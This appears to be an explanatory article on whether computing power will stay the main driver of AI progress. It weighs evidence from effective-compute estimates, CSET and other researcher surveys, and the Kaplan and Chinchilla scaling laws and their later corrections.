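# Will computing power remain the main driver of AI progress? Compute, data and algorithms over the coming decade

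## What are the inputs to AI progress, and what would it mean for one to matter more?

Researchers usually trace the rapid improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2012 to three inputs: computing power, or "compute"; the data from which systems learn; and the algorithms that govern the learning. OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, named these three in its 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the same division in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review with expert advisers from over 30 countries. Researchers disagree about whether compute will remain the main driver over the coming decade, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because "main driver" can mean several things.

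### Compute, data and algorithms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in connected layers. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the errors in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. It repeats this a great many times. The trained network, or model, has skills that no programmer wrote into it.

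Compute is the amount of arithmetic that all this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. OpenAI's analysts used two methods to estimate the figure for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that popularised many-layered networks ("deep learning") in 2012. First, they multiplied the operations needed for a single image by the number of images, the number of passes through them and a factor for the extra work of adjusting the weights, which gave about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Second, they started from the hardware. Two graphics chips ran for five to six days, and if they did useful work at a third of their rated speed, the total was about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two estimates are closer than usual, since OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

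Developers can use compute to improve a model simply by doing a bigger training run. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, OpenAI raised training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of its GPT language models until GPT-5, which did not follow the pattern.

Data means the text, images, recordings and practice tasks used in training, and both its amount and its quality matter. Developers filter web pages, remove duplicates and increasingly write or generate examples of the skills they want. An extreme case is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself.

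The standard example of a better algorithm is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer has an "attention" mechanism that compares the words of a passage with each other and gives more weight to the most relevant ones. Most leading general-purpose models now use some version of the Transformer.

The inputs overlap. The number of training examples is one of the factors in the AlexNet calculation, so a developer who adds data to a run normally adds compute as well. Better data and better algorithms are also hard to tell apart from outside a company, and many authors measure them together as "algorithmic progress", though "software progress" is the more accurate term.

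Research talent and money contribute to AI progress indirectly. Researchers invent the algorithms, choose the data and decide which training runs are worth making, while money pays for the researchers, the data and the chips. AI companies spend most of their money on compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer that had to publish its accounts because of its stock-market listing, spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff. These figures don't measure how much each input contributes to progress, and a few researchers with a good idea may be worth more than their salaries suggest.

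### Training, inference and experiment compute

A company can use the same chips for training, inference and experiments. Training compute is used to produce a particular model, first through pre-training on a very large and varied body of data, then through post-training, which refines the model with selected examples or with rewards for good answers. Inference compute is used to run the finished model each time someone asks it a question. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use a lot more of it. Experiment compute is used for trial runs that show which methods work.

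AI laboratories do trial runs before committing to an expensive one. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a laboratory wants to be sure of its algorithms before it bets on a large run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes him and notes that the large companies put much of their compute into testing training recipes.

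AI developers can spend several times as much on research compute as on the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and training models that were never released. Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed.

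GPT-5 shows why it helps to keep the categories apart. Bengio and colleagues judge that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. OpenAI's total computing power still grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2025 research and inference each used roughly half of it. Looking only at training runs could therefore give the misleading impression that compute had become less important to the company.

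### Putting software and compute in one unit

OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. To measure the gain from better software, researchers estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement.

Suppose an old training method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score, and a new method reaches the same score with 25. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If a laboratory also increases its compute from 100 units to 300 and uses the new method, it should do as well as the old method would have done with 300 × 4 = 1,200 units. Its effective compute is therefore 1,200 units, a twelvefold rise, with a factor of three from hardware and a factor of four from software.

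*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives the general definition. For an old algorithm A and a new one A′, the compute-equivalent gain is a function f(C) such that A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C. In the example, f(100) = 4, because 100/4 = 25. The gain is a function of C because it can change with scale, so the figure of 1,200 holds only if the factor is still 4 for the larger run. According to Epoch AI, the gain in the paper's comparison of a modern Transformer with an LSTM rose from 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

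An outsider can sometimes work out a gain from published results. Davidson and colleagues describe the procedure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They look for a smaller model that has some improvement and outscores a larger model that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible, then compare the training compute of the two. If the larger model used ten times as much, the improvement was worth at least a factor of ten, and possibly more, since the smaller model scored higher.

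Every such number depends on the choice of test. A change that quadruples efficiency in mathematics may do little for translation, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites the need to choose one metric as a reason effective compute is harder to measure than training compute. Distillation causes a different problem because it greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of skill but does not, by itself, give the laboratory a model better than the teacher. Efficiency at existing levels of capability can therefore improve a lot while the most capable models improve only a little.

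In an early calculation of this kind, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (OpenAI, 2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Training compute grew 300,000-fold, and efficiency accounted for the remaining factor of 25. Yearly rates multiply in the same way. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year, software alone doubles effective compute every year. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a doubling time of about nine months. For more recent models, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute by a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, so effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. The efficiency figure is much less certain than the training compute figure.

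### The growth of training compute since 2012

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012, which is more than a tenfold increase every year. It grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Between 1959 and 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly as fast as computer chips improved. OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers learning to use many chips at once and becoming willing to pay for them.

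That pace has not lasted. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reported in 2022 that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 network, only twice the multiple for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. CSET judged that training costs, the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors would make the old rate impossible to sustain, and that a slowdown might already have begun.

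Growth fell below OpenAI's trend but has stayed very fast. According to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet. Developers publish few figures for their newest models, so the most recent part of the trend relies heavily on outside estimates.

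Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year, while the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these increase training compute about fivefold a year. Part of the extra money has paid for longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates account for about a third of the growth since 2018.

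According to Bengio and colleagues, training datasets have also grown, by an average of 2.5 times a year, and algorithmic efficiency has improved by two to six times a year. Multiplying both rates by the growth in compute would count the extra data twice, because the compute figure already includes the operations spent on it.

### Three meanings of "matters more"

Someone who calls compute the most important input may mean that it explains most of the progress so far. Epoch AI makes this kind of claim when it says that scale dominates the story. Checking the claim requires dividing past gains among the inputs. Because the inputs multiply, researchers usually do this by counting doublings or factors of ten. Even then, the division is partly a matter of convention, because some algorithms help only in large training runs.

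A laboratory planning next year's budget must also ask which input would bring the largest gain if increased slightly. The answer depends on prices and on how far the laboratory has already pushed each input. The comparison also needs a common unit, usually a dollar of spending, because comparing one more chip with one more researcher makes no sense.

Governments that restrict chip exports and investors who worry about electricity want to know which shortage would slow AI progress most. The answer depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. If better algorithms can make up for missing chips, a chip shortage does limited harm, however much chips contributed in the past. But if laboratories need chips to find those algorithms, the harm is greater than it looks, because the shortage also slows algorithmic research.

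The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical laboratory illustrates. Its effective compute has grown 100,000-fold over five years, or tenfold a year. Compute contributed a factor of 1,000 to that total, algorithms a factor of 20 and data a factor of 5. The laboratory has now used all the suitable data it can find, and a larger training run would bring no improvement without new data.

| Input | Contribution over the past five years | Gain from the next $100 million | Yearly growth if the input stopped growing |
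|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1,000× | 1.05× | 2.5× |
| Algorithms | 20× | 1.25× | 5.5× |
| Data | 5× | 1.15× | 1.8× |

Compute contributed most to past progress, accounting for three of the five factors of ten. Spending the laboratory's next $100 million on compute would help least, however, because it would enlarge the stock of chips by only 5%. Data contributed least to past progress, but a halt in its supply would do the most damage, because extra compute would become useless and only the 1.8-fold yearly improvement in algorithms would remain. If further training on the laboratory's existing data still improved its models, a halt in the supply of chips would do the most damage instead.

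Researchers who expect compute to drive less AI progress in the coming decade than in the last may doubt that larger training runs will keep producing gains, or may only doubt that anyone will be able to supply the compute for them. In a 2022 paper, for example, CSET credited the previous decade's breakthroughs largely to compute, but still advised policymakers to put attracting and training researchers ahead of outspending rivals on computing power. It expected growth in compute to slow, and an input that grows more slowly will contribute less to progress even if each additional unit is worth as much as before.

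## What do AI researchers expect when they are asked?

In June and July 2022, CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what drives progress in their field. Of those who answered, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress over the past decade, and 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next. For better algorithms, the share who strongly agreed rose from 31% to 53%. The respondents did not go as far as forecasting that algorithms will overtake compute as the main driver of AI, though some readers have interpreted the results that way. Respondents' answers also varied with how much compute they used themselves.

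### Who answered the CSET survey

CSET published its first report on the survey, *The Main Resource is the Human*, in April 2023. The report's lead author, the research analyst Micah Musser, had also co-written CSET's 2022 forecast that growth in compute would slow. In a second publication, *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues describe how the team found its respondents.

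The team first collected 27,172 email addresses for people who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021 while working at a US institution. Academics write most of the papers in these venues, Gelles and Kinoshita explain in the AIhub interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), so the team added people from industry. It searched LinkedIn data for machine-learning and AI engineers and for technical staff at 46 AI start-ups, drew about 5,000 profiles at random and found email addresses for 3,894 of them.

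Most of the invitations went out in June 2022, after three pilot rounds in late spring. A screening question removed anyone who did not build, develop, study or maintain AI systems at least some of the time. Gelles and colleagues include in their results both the 410 people who completed the questionnaire and the 123 who completed part of it. They give no response rate, but 533 responses from 31,066 addresses is about 1.7%.

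Musser defended the survey against this objection at a May 2023 CSET event, *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI?* He said many of the addresses were probably out of date, so the response rate among people who saw the invitation must have been higher. He also argued that the number of responses matters more than the rate, and he believed this was the second-largest survey of AI researchers until then.

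He is right about sampling error. If the respondents were a random sample of the field, chance alone would rarely put a figure such as 59% off by more than four or five percentage points. But a large sample does not correct for differences between the people who replied and those who ignored the email. Researchers with strong feelings about compute, in either direction, had more reason to complete the questionnaire, which took a median of eight minutes. The team also collected 47 responses through its own networks and left them out of the main analysis. According to the notes that CSET published with its code, including them changes none of the core results, though 47 responses were probably too few to change much.

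Of the 410 people who finished, 274 (67%) worked in academia, 120 (29%) in industry and 14 (3%) in government. Most of the industry group (84 people) worked for companies with more than 500 employees. Gelles and colleagues do not report how many of them, if any, developed frontier models. The sample included 151 people who worked on computer vision, 143 on language, 80 on reinforcement learning and 72 on robotics, with some working in more than one field. Language researchers made up no more than about a third of the sample.

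The academics may have come from a wide range of universities, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Musser said at the CSET event that they divided about evenly between the world's top 50 universities, those ranked 51 to 200 and those ranked lower. In the conference paper, the same breakdown counts university email domains, including those of people who were invited but never replied, so it describes the mailing list better than the respondents.

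### Ratings for the past decade and the next

Respondents gave their level of agreement with the claim that AI progress over the past decade was the result of each of five factors. They then did the same for the coming decade. Gelles and colleagues report the share who chose "strongly agree":

| Factor | Drove the past decade | Will drive the next decade | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
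| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 (significant) |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| More support for AI projects | 33% | 42% | +9 |
| Larger number of researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 (significant) |

The team used a Mann-Whitney U test to check which changes might be due to chance. This test checks whether the answers in one set tend to rank higher than those in another, using every level of agreement, not only the highest. The team also applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run several tests at once. Only the changes for compute and algorithms met this stricter standard, both with p < .001. If researchers really saw the two decades alike, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

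The Mann-Whitney test is a slightly odd choice because it treats the two sets of answers as coming from different people, when the same people answered both questions. A test that matched each person's two answers would normally detect smaller changes. The results for compute and algorithms therefore probably hold, and the nine-point rise for support might also have been significant.

The respondents rated each factor separately and could strongly agree with all five, so they did not rank the factors or choose a main one. The percentages add up to 202 for the past decade and 214 for the next, but they would add up to 100 if each person had picked one main driver. *The AI innovation race*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, wrongly reports that CSET asked which factor was the most important, and that only 40% thought computing power would be the main driver in future. Musser made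 a smaller mistake at the CSET event when he said that compute had the lowest share of strong agreement for the next decade, as the share for the number of researchers was lower, at 35%.

The figure for compute also counts only researchers who strongly agreed. A researcher who moved from "strongly agree" to "agree" would lower it while still expecting compute to drive progress, and the 60% who did not strongly agree could include many such people. Even on this strict measure, compute for the next decade is only four points behind data and two behind support for AI projects, and algorithms are the one factor with a clear lead.

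A reader also can't tell from two totals how many individuals changed their ratings. Suppose that exactly 100 people answered both questions about compute, and that 59 strongly agreed about the past and 40 about the future. The number who dropped from strong agreement to a lower rating could be as low as 19, if 40 people strongly agreed both times, or as high as 59, if all of them lowered their rating and 40 of the other 41 people raised theirs. For data, where the totals barely moved, the number could be anywhere from 3 to 47, so people may have disagreed a lot about whether data will matter more or less than before.

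Gelles and colleagues introduce the table by writing that most respondents think compute's role will stay the same or decrease. That is a claim about individuals, but their paper doesn't report how many people lowered, kept or raised their rating. Outsiders cannot work out the number either, because restrictions in CSET's ethics approval have kept it from releasing the raw answers. Even if the claim is correct, it groups researchers who expect compute to matter as much as ever with those who expect it to matter less.

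The ratings also do not show whether respondents doubted the value of larger training runs or, like CSET in 2022, expected growth in compute to slow.

### Why fewer researchers expected compute to drive the next decade

Researchers who used more compute considered it more important. Gelles and colleagues asked respondents how many GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) they had used on their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years. Those who reported more GPU-hours agreed more strongly that compute had driven AI progress over the past decade and would drive it over the next. They also worried more about running short of compute and, according to CSET, more often chose it as their top spending priority.

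The correlation helps explain why respondents differed from each other. It is less useful for explaining the fall from 59% to 40%, because heavy users rated compute more highly for both decades. Explaining the fall would require knowing whether heavy users' ratings fell by less than other people's, which the conference paper does not report.

The sample limits how far the result applies to the companies that build frontier models. So few respondents chose the questionnaire's top category, for projects of more than 500,000 GPU-hours, that Gelles and colleagues had to merge it with the category below, which began at 50,001. They also warn that the sample had too few language modellers and heavy users for strong conclusions about either group. If the correlation continues beyond the range the survey covered, staff at the largest AI companies would have expected considerably more of compute than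 the average respondent did.

At the CSET event, Musser gave two possible reasons why some researchers use so much more compute than others. Everyone might want large amounts, with only a few able to get them. Or extra compute might help much more in some fields than in others, so researchers who want to use a lot of it move into those fields. He thought the survey gave some support to the second explanation, because the researchers who most wanted more compute were those who already used the most. If that explanation is right, heavy and light users could both have been describing their own part of AI correctly, and they may have had different things in mind when they rated the causes of "AI progress".

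Musser made a similar point in a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*. He wrote that most graphs of the rapid growth in training compute draw on one database of notable models. Of the 25 most recent models in it with known compute, about 75% were language models, although far fewer than three-quarters of AI researchers worked on language. He concluded that the graphs showed the computing needs of one speciality and that policymakers should consider the rest of the field too.

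Tim Hwang of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, objected at the event that language models were the most important breakthrough in years, so perhaps the needs of language modellers should count for more than those of the average researcher. Musser replied that the strategic value of language models was open to question and that governments do not usually fund basic science by betting on a single line of research. His reply is fair as a point about public funding but weaker as one about what will drive AI progress, because the most capable general-purpose systems grew out of the language models that he had called "anomalous". A survey dominated by people who work on other things, or on a much smaller scale, is indirect evidence for a forecast about those systems.

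The respondents' own projects may also have influenced their expectations. Gelles and colleagues asked them about whichever of their projects had contributed most to their field. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success for 90% of respondents, large amounts of compute for 52%, and unique data for 51%. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while only about a fifth would first buy more or better compute and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

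Over the previous two years, respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or researchers than because they lacked compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub that these results surprised them, because the public debate had led them to expect researchers to put compute above everything else. Their explanation is that academics with little compute have already adapted by choosing fields and projects that need less. One respondent described doing this and said there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. Another complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more. A question about shortages would identify only the second respondent as short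 of compute, although both face the same limit.

So a researcher can be free of any compute constraint because they earlier chose to avoid the work that would create one. Gelles and Kinoshita accept that more compute might let researchers solve problems that are now out of reach. The answers about budgets and abandoned projects measure what would help a typical existing project, not what would advance the field as a whole. The respondents seem to have distinguished between the two. Only a fifth would have spent new money on compute first, yet 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven the field's progress.

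Their preferences also depended on how the question was asked. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 people chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Apparently, many who would not spend their own budget on compute first would still be glad to receive it free. Gelles and colleagues suggest that this is because government compute can serve almost any project, whereas a particular dataset or technician may not.

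CSET's 2023 report suggests, in a passage quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, that the predicted rise of algorithms may reflect what researchers enjoy. Researchers tend to find brute force less interesting than ideas that need their own creativity. The report also expresses doubt that the field has fully accepted what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called *The Bitter Lesson*, that methods which exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human insight.

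The table only partly supports this explanation. If respondents simply favoured ingenuity, they should also have credited it for the past decade's progress, but compute came first among the five factors for that period and algorithms came last, at 31%. The share who strongly agreed that more researchers would drive progress rose by only three points, which is also hard to reconcile with simple self-importance. A bias could still affect forecasts more than memories, because respondents had seen larger models succeed over the previous decade but had no comparable record to constrain their hopes for a more inventive future. The survey has no question that would distinguish such hopes from considered forecasts.

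Timing is another possible explanation. The team finished collecting responses four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-3 was already two years old, so researchers had some idea of what large language models could do. But many had not yet seen such a model become a product with a hundred million users, or seen companies start spending more in response. A researcher who doubted in mid-2022 that anyone would pay for much larger training runs would have had good reason to reconsider a year later.

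Researchers did change their minds on other questions in this period. AI Impacts, a group that runs large surveys of AI researchers, asked them mostly the same questions in 2022 and again fourteen months later, in October 2023. Between the two surveys, the expected time until AI reaches human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question. After such a large shift, it is risky to treat any opinion from mid-2022 as current. The shift does not show whether researchers also came to expect more from compute, because they could have expected faster progress to come from better algorithms instead of larger training runs.

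### Surveys about progress already made

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had 2,778 participants from six leading AI publication venues, several times as many as CSET's survey. The questions about the causes of progress covered only the past. Participants estimated how much less AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computation, the effort put into larger and more available datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

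On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least. This is close to the CSET result for the past decade, where compute came first and algorithms and the number of researchers came last. The two teams worded their questions very differently and drew on different samples, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone that AI researchers credit compute with much of recent progress and rate their own contribution more modestly.

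However, the AI Impacts estimates were fairly even across the five inputs, and AI Impacts concludes that this counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. That conclusion holds for the price of computing. It is harder to extend to the amount of compute developers used, because that amount grew mostly through higher spending, and the survey listed funding separately. A participant who believed that ever larger training runs explained most of the progress could have divided the credit between cheaper computing and funding. Adding those two estimates together would not isolate the contribution of compute, because funding also pays for researchers and data.

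The authors also suspect that some participants misunderstood the questions. For every input, an unexpectedly large number answered either 0%, meaning that half as much of it would have made no difference, or 100%, meaning that there would have been no progress at all. Both answers are hard to believe for something like funding. These extreme answers pull the averages for all the inputs towards the middle, which could partly explain why they are so even.

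### Surveys about progress still to come

Surveys about the future have covered different goals and periods, so their results can't be compared directly with CSET's. The oldest also gives reason to be cautious about such forecasts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the views of 170 respondents surveyed in 2012 and 2013, just as deep learning was taking off. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to "high-level machine intelligence", roughly a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could select any number of items from a list.

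Respondents most often chose cognitive science, the study of how minds work (47.9%). Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine abilities such as memory and reasoning in one system, and algorithms drawn from the study of the brain each had 42.0%. Artificial neural networks had 39.6%, faster computing hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%, while 32.5% of respondents chose "other method(s) currently completely unknown".

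Gelles and colleagues summarise this as a ranking, with certain algorithmic approaches first, computation second and data third. There were so few respondents that the gap between hardware and data amounts to about three people. The order of the methods is more informative, because these experts chose cognitive science more often than neural networks, large datasets or fast hardware, and those three together went on to produce most of the advances of the following decade. The question was about a distant goal, which may yet turn out to need cognitive science, but the answers would have been a poor guide to that decade.

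In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences what would happen if researchers had unlimited compute. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that 51.2% expected the rate of progress to at least double. The paper rightly presents this as a consensus that compute has a positive effect. But nearly half of the participants expected a smaller increase even with unlimited compute, presumably because they thought something else, such as ideas, data or researchers' time, would soon hold progress back. The survey had no matching question about unlimited data or talent, as Gelles and colleagues point out, so it cannot show whether respondents thought compute was the tighter limit.

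Participants in the same survey also considered OpenAI's finding that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Their combined forecast was a more than 75% chance that this trend would continue for another ten years, but growth had already dropped well below that rate by 2020. AI researchers can therefore overestimate the supply of compute, as well as misjudge which methods will succeed.

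Researchers who work on language are closer to the technology behind today's leading models than most of CSET's respondents were. In May and June 2022, just before CSET's main survey, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, which received 480 responses from researchers in natural language processing. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the compute and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, perhaps because the researchers who believed in scale were the most visible.

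The statement left no room for new techniques, so a respondent could reject it and still expect compute to contribute more than anything else. The same is true of a question in the 2025 report of a panel on the future of AI research, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

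The AAAI result shows that doubt about scale remained widespread after ChatGPT's success, so the CSET survey's early date cannot fully explain its respondents' caution. But researchers can doubt that scale is sufficient without expecting compute to matter less than before. If general intelligence requires a new method, developers may need enormous amounts of compute to find and run it. Neither AI Impacts in 2023 nor the AAAI panel in 2025 asked people to rate the importance of compute for both the past decade and the next, as CSET had, so their results don't show whether researchers now expect more from compute than they did in 2022.

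## What do scaling laws say about trading one input for another?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The best-known laws imply that extra compute can make up for missing data at first, but that as the shortage grows, the compute needed rises steeply until no amount is enough. They are less informative about algorithms, which do not appear in the formula, and about what a model with a given error can do.

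Researchers call this error the "loss". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. A loss of 1.94 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 14%. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody could predict every word of a text.

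### Why two famous laws gave different advice

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Their largest dataset had 23 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They found that loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other two were plentiful. This means that each doubling of an input multiplied the loss by a fixed factor, which was 0.95 for the number of parameters. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss.

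They then worked out how a laboratory should spend a growing compute budget, C. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so ten times the compute called for a model about 5.4 times as large but only about 1.9 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote, and developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, had 280 billion, but each was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

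Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, concluded instead that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate as each other when compute increases. The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the results. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, where 0.50 means that size and data grow at the same rate. By their estimate, a model as large as GPT-3 should have been trained on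 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam, against 60.0% for Gopher. Training a smaller model on more data had produced a better model.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan and colleagues had made a mistake in the earlier study with the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run, so the shorter runs ended before the rate had come down and gave worse results than they would have with a schedule that matched their length.

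*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting the suspected faults in turn. The size exponent started at 0.84, close to the 0.88 that the 2020 team found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text a model reads between weight updates). Counting the compute used by the network's last layer brought it down to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period of low learning rates, brought it to 0.60. The original warm-up had lasted about as long as an ideal run for the smallest models. Matching the learning rate's decline to the length of each run brought the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size, with no decline in the learning rate, brought it to 0.50.

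Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference to how parameters were counted. The 2020 team left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model, but they make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song simulated results from the Chinchilla formula, leaving out the embeddings and using the 2020 model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73.

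The two explanations overlap, since both involve parts of the network that matter much only in small models. They also show why extrapolation is risky. The 2020 curves looked straight over many orders of magnitude, but details that mattered only at small scale had changed their slope, and developers applied the resulting advice to models more than a hundred times as large as any in the experiments.

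### Deriving the best balance of size and data

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a limited model and the third is the penalty for limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

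Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

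If C is fixed, then D = C/(6N), and a larger model must make do with less data. Raising N shrinks the size penalty and increases the data penalty. The loss is lowest where a tiny change in N makes the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and substituting D = C/(6N) gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G is a constant, (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so a hundredfold rise in compute should go into a model ten times as large with ten times the data. If β is smaller than α, extra data reduces its penalty more slowly, so data has to grow faster than model size to keep the two in balance.

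### The corrected constants

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI had no access to the original results, so they recovered 240 usable training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they found that the formula fitted these runs poorly. The formula also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods gave 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published margins of error were so narrow that the DeepMind team would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them.

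There were two causes. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors where it should have added them up, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula as

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

which brings the recommended ratio back to about 20 tokens per parameter. The size exponent becomes 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, so equal growth is well within the margin of error. The correction therefore supports the original advice while changing the formula behind it.

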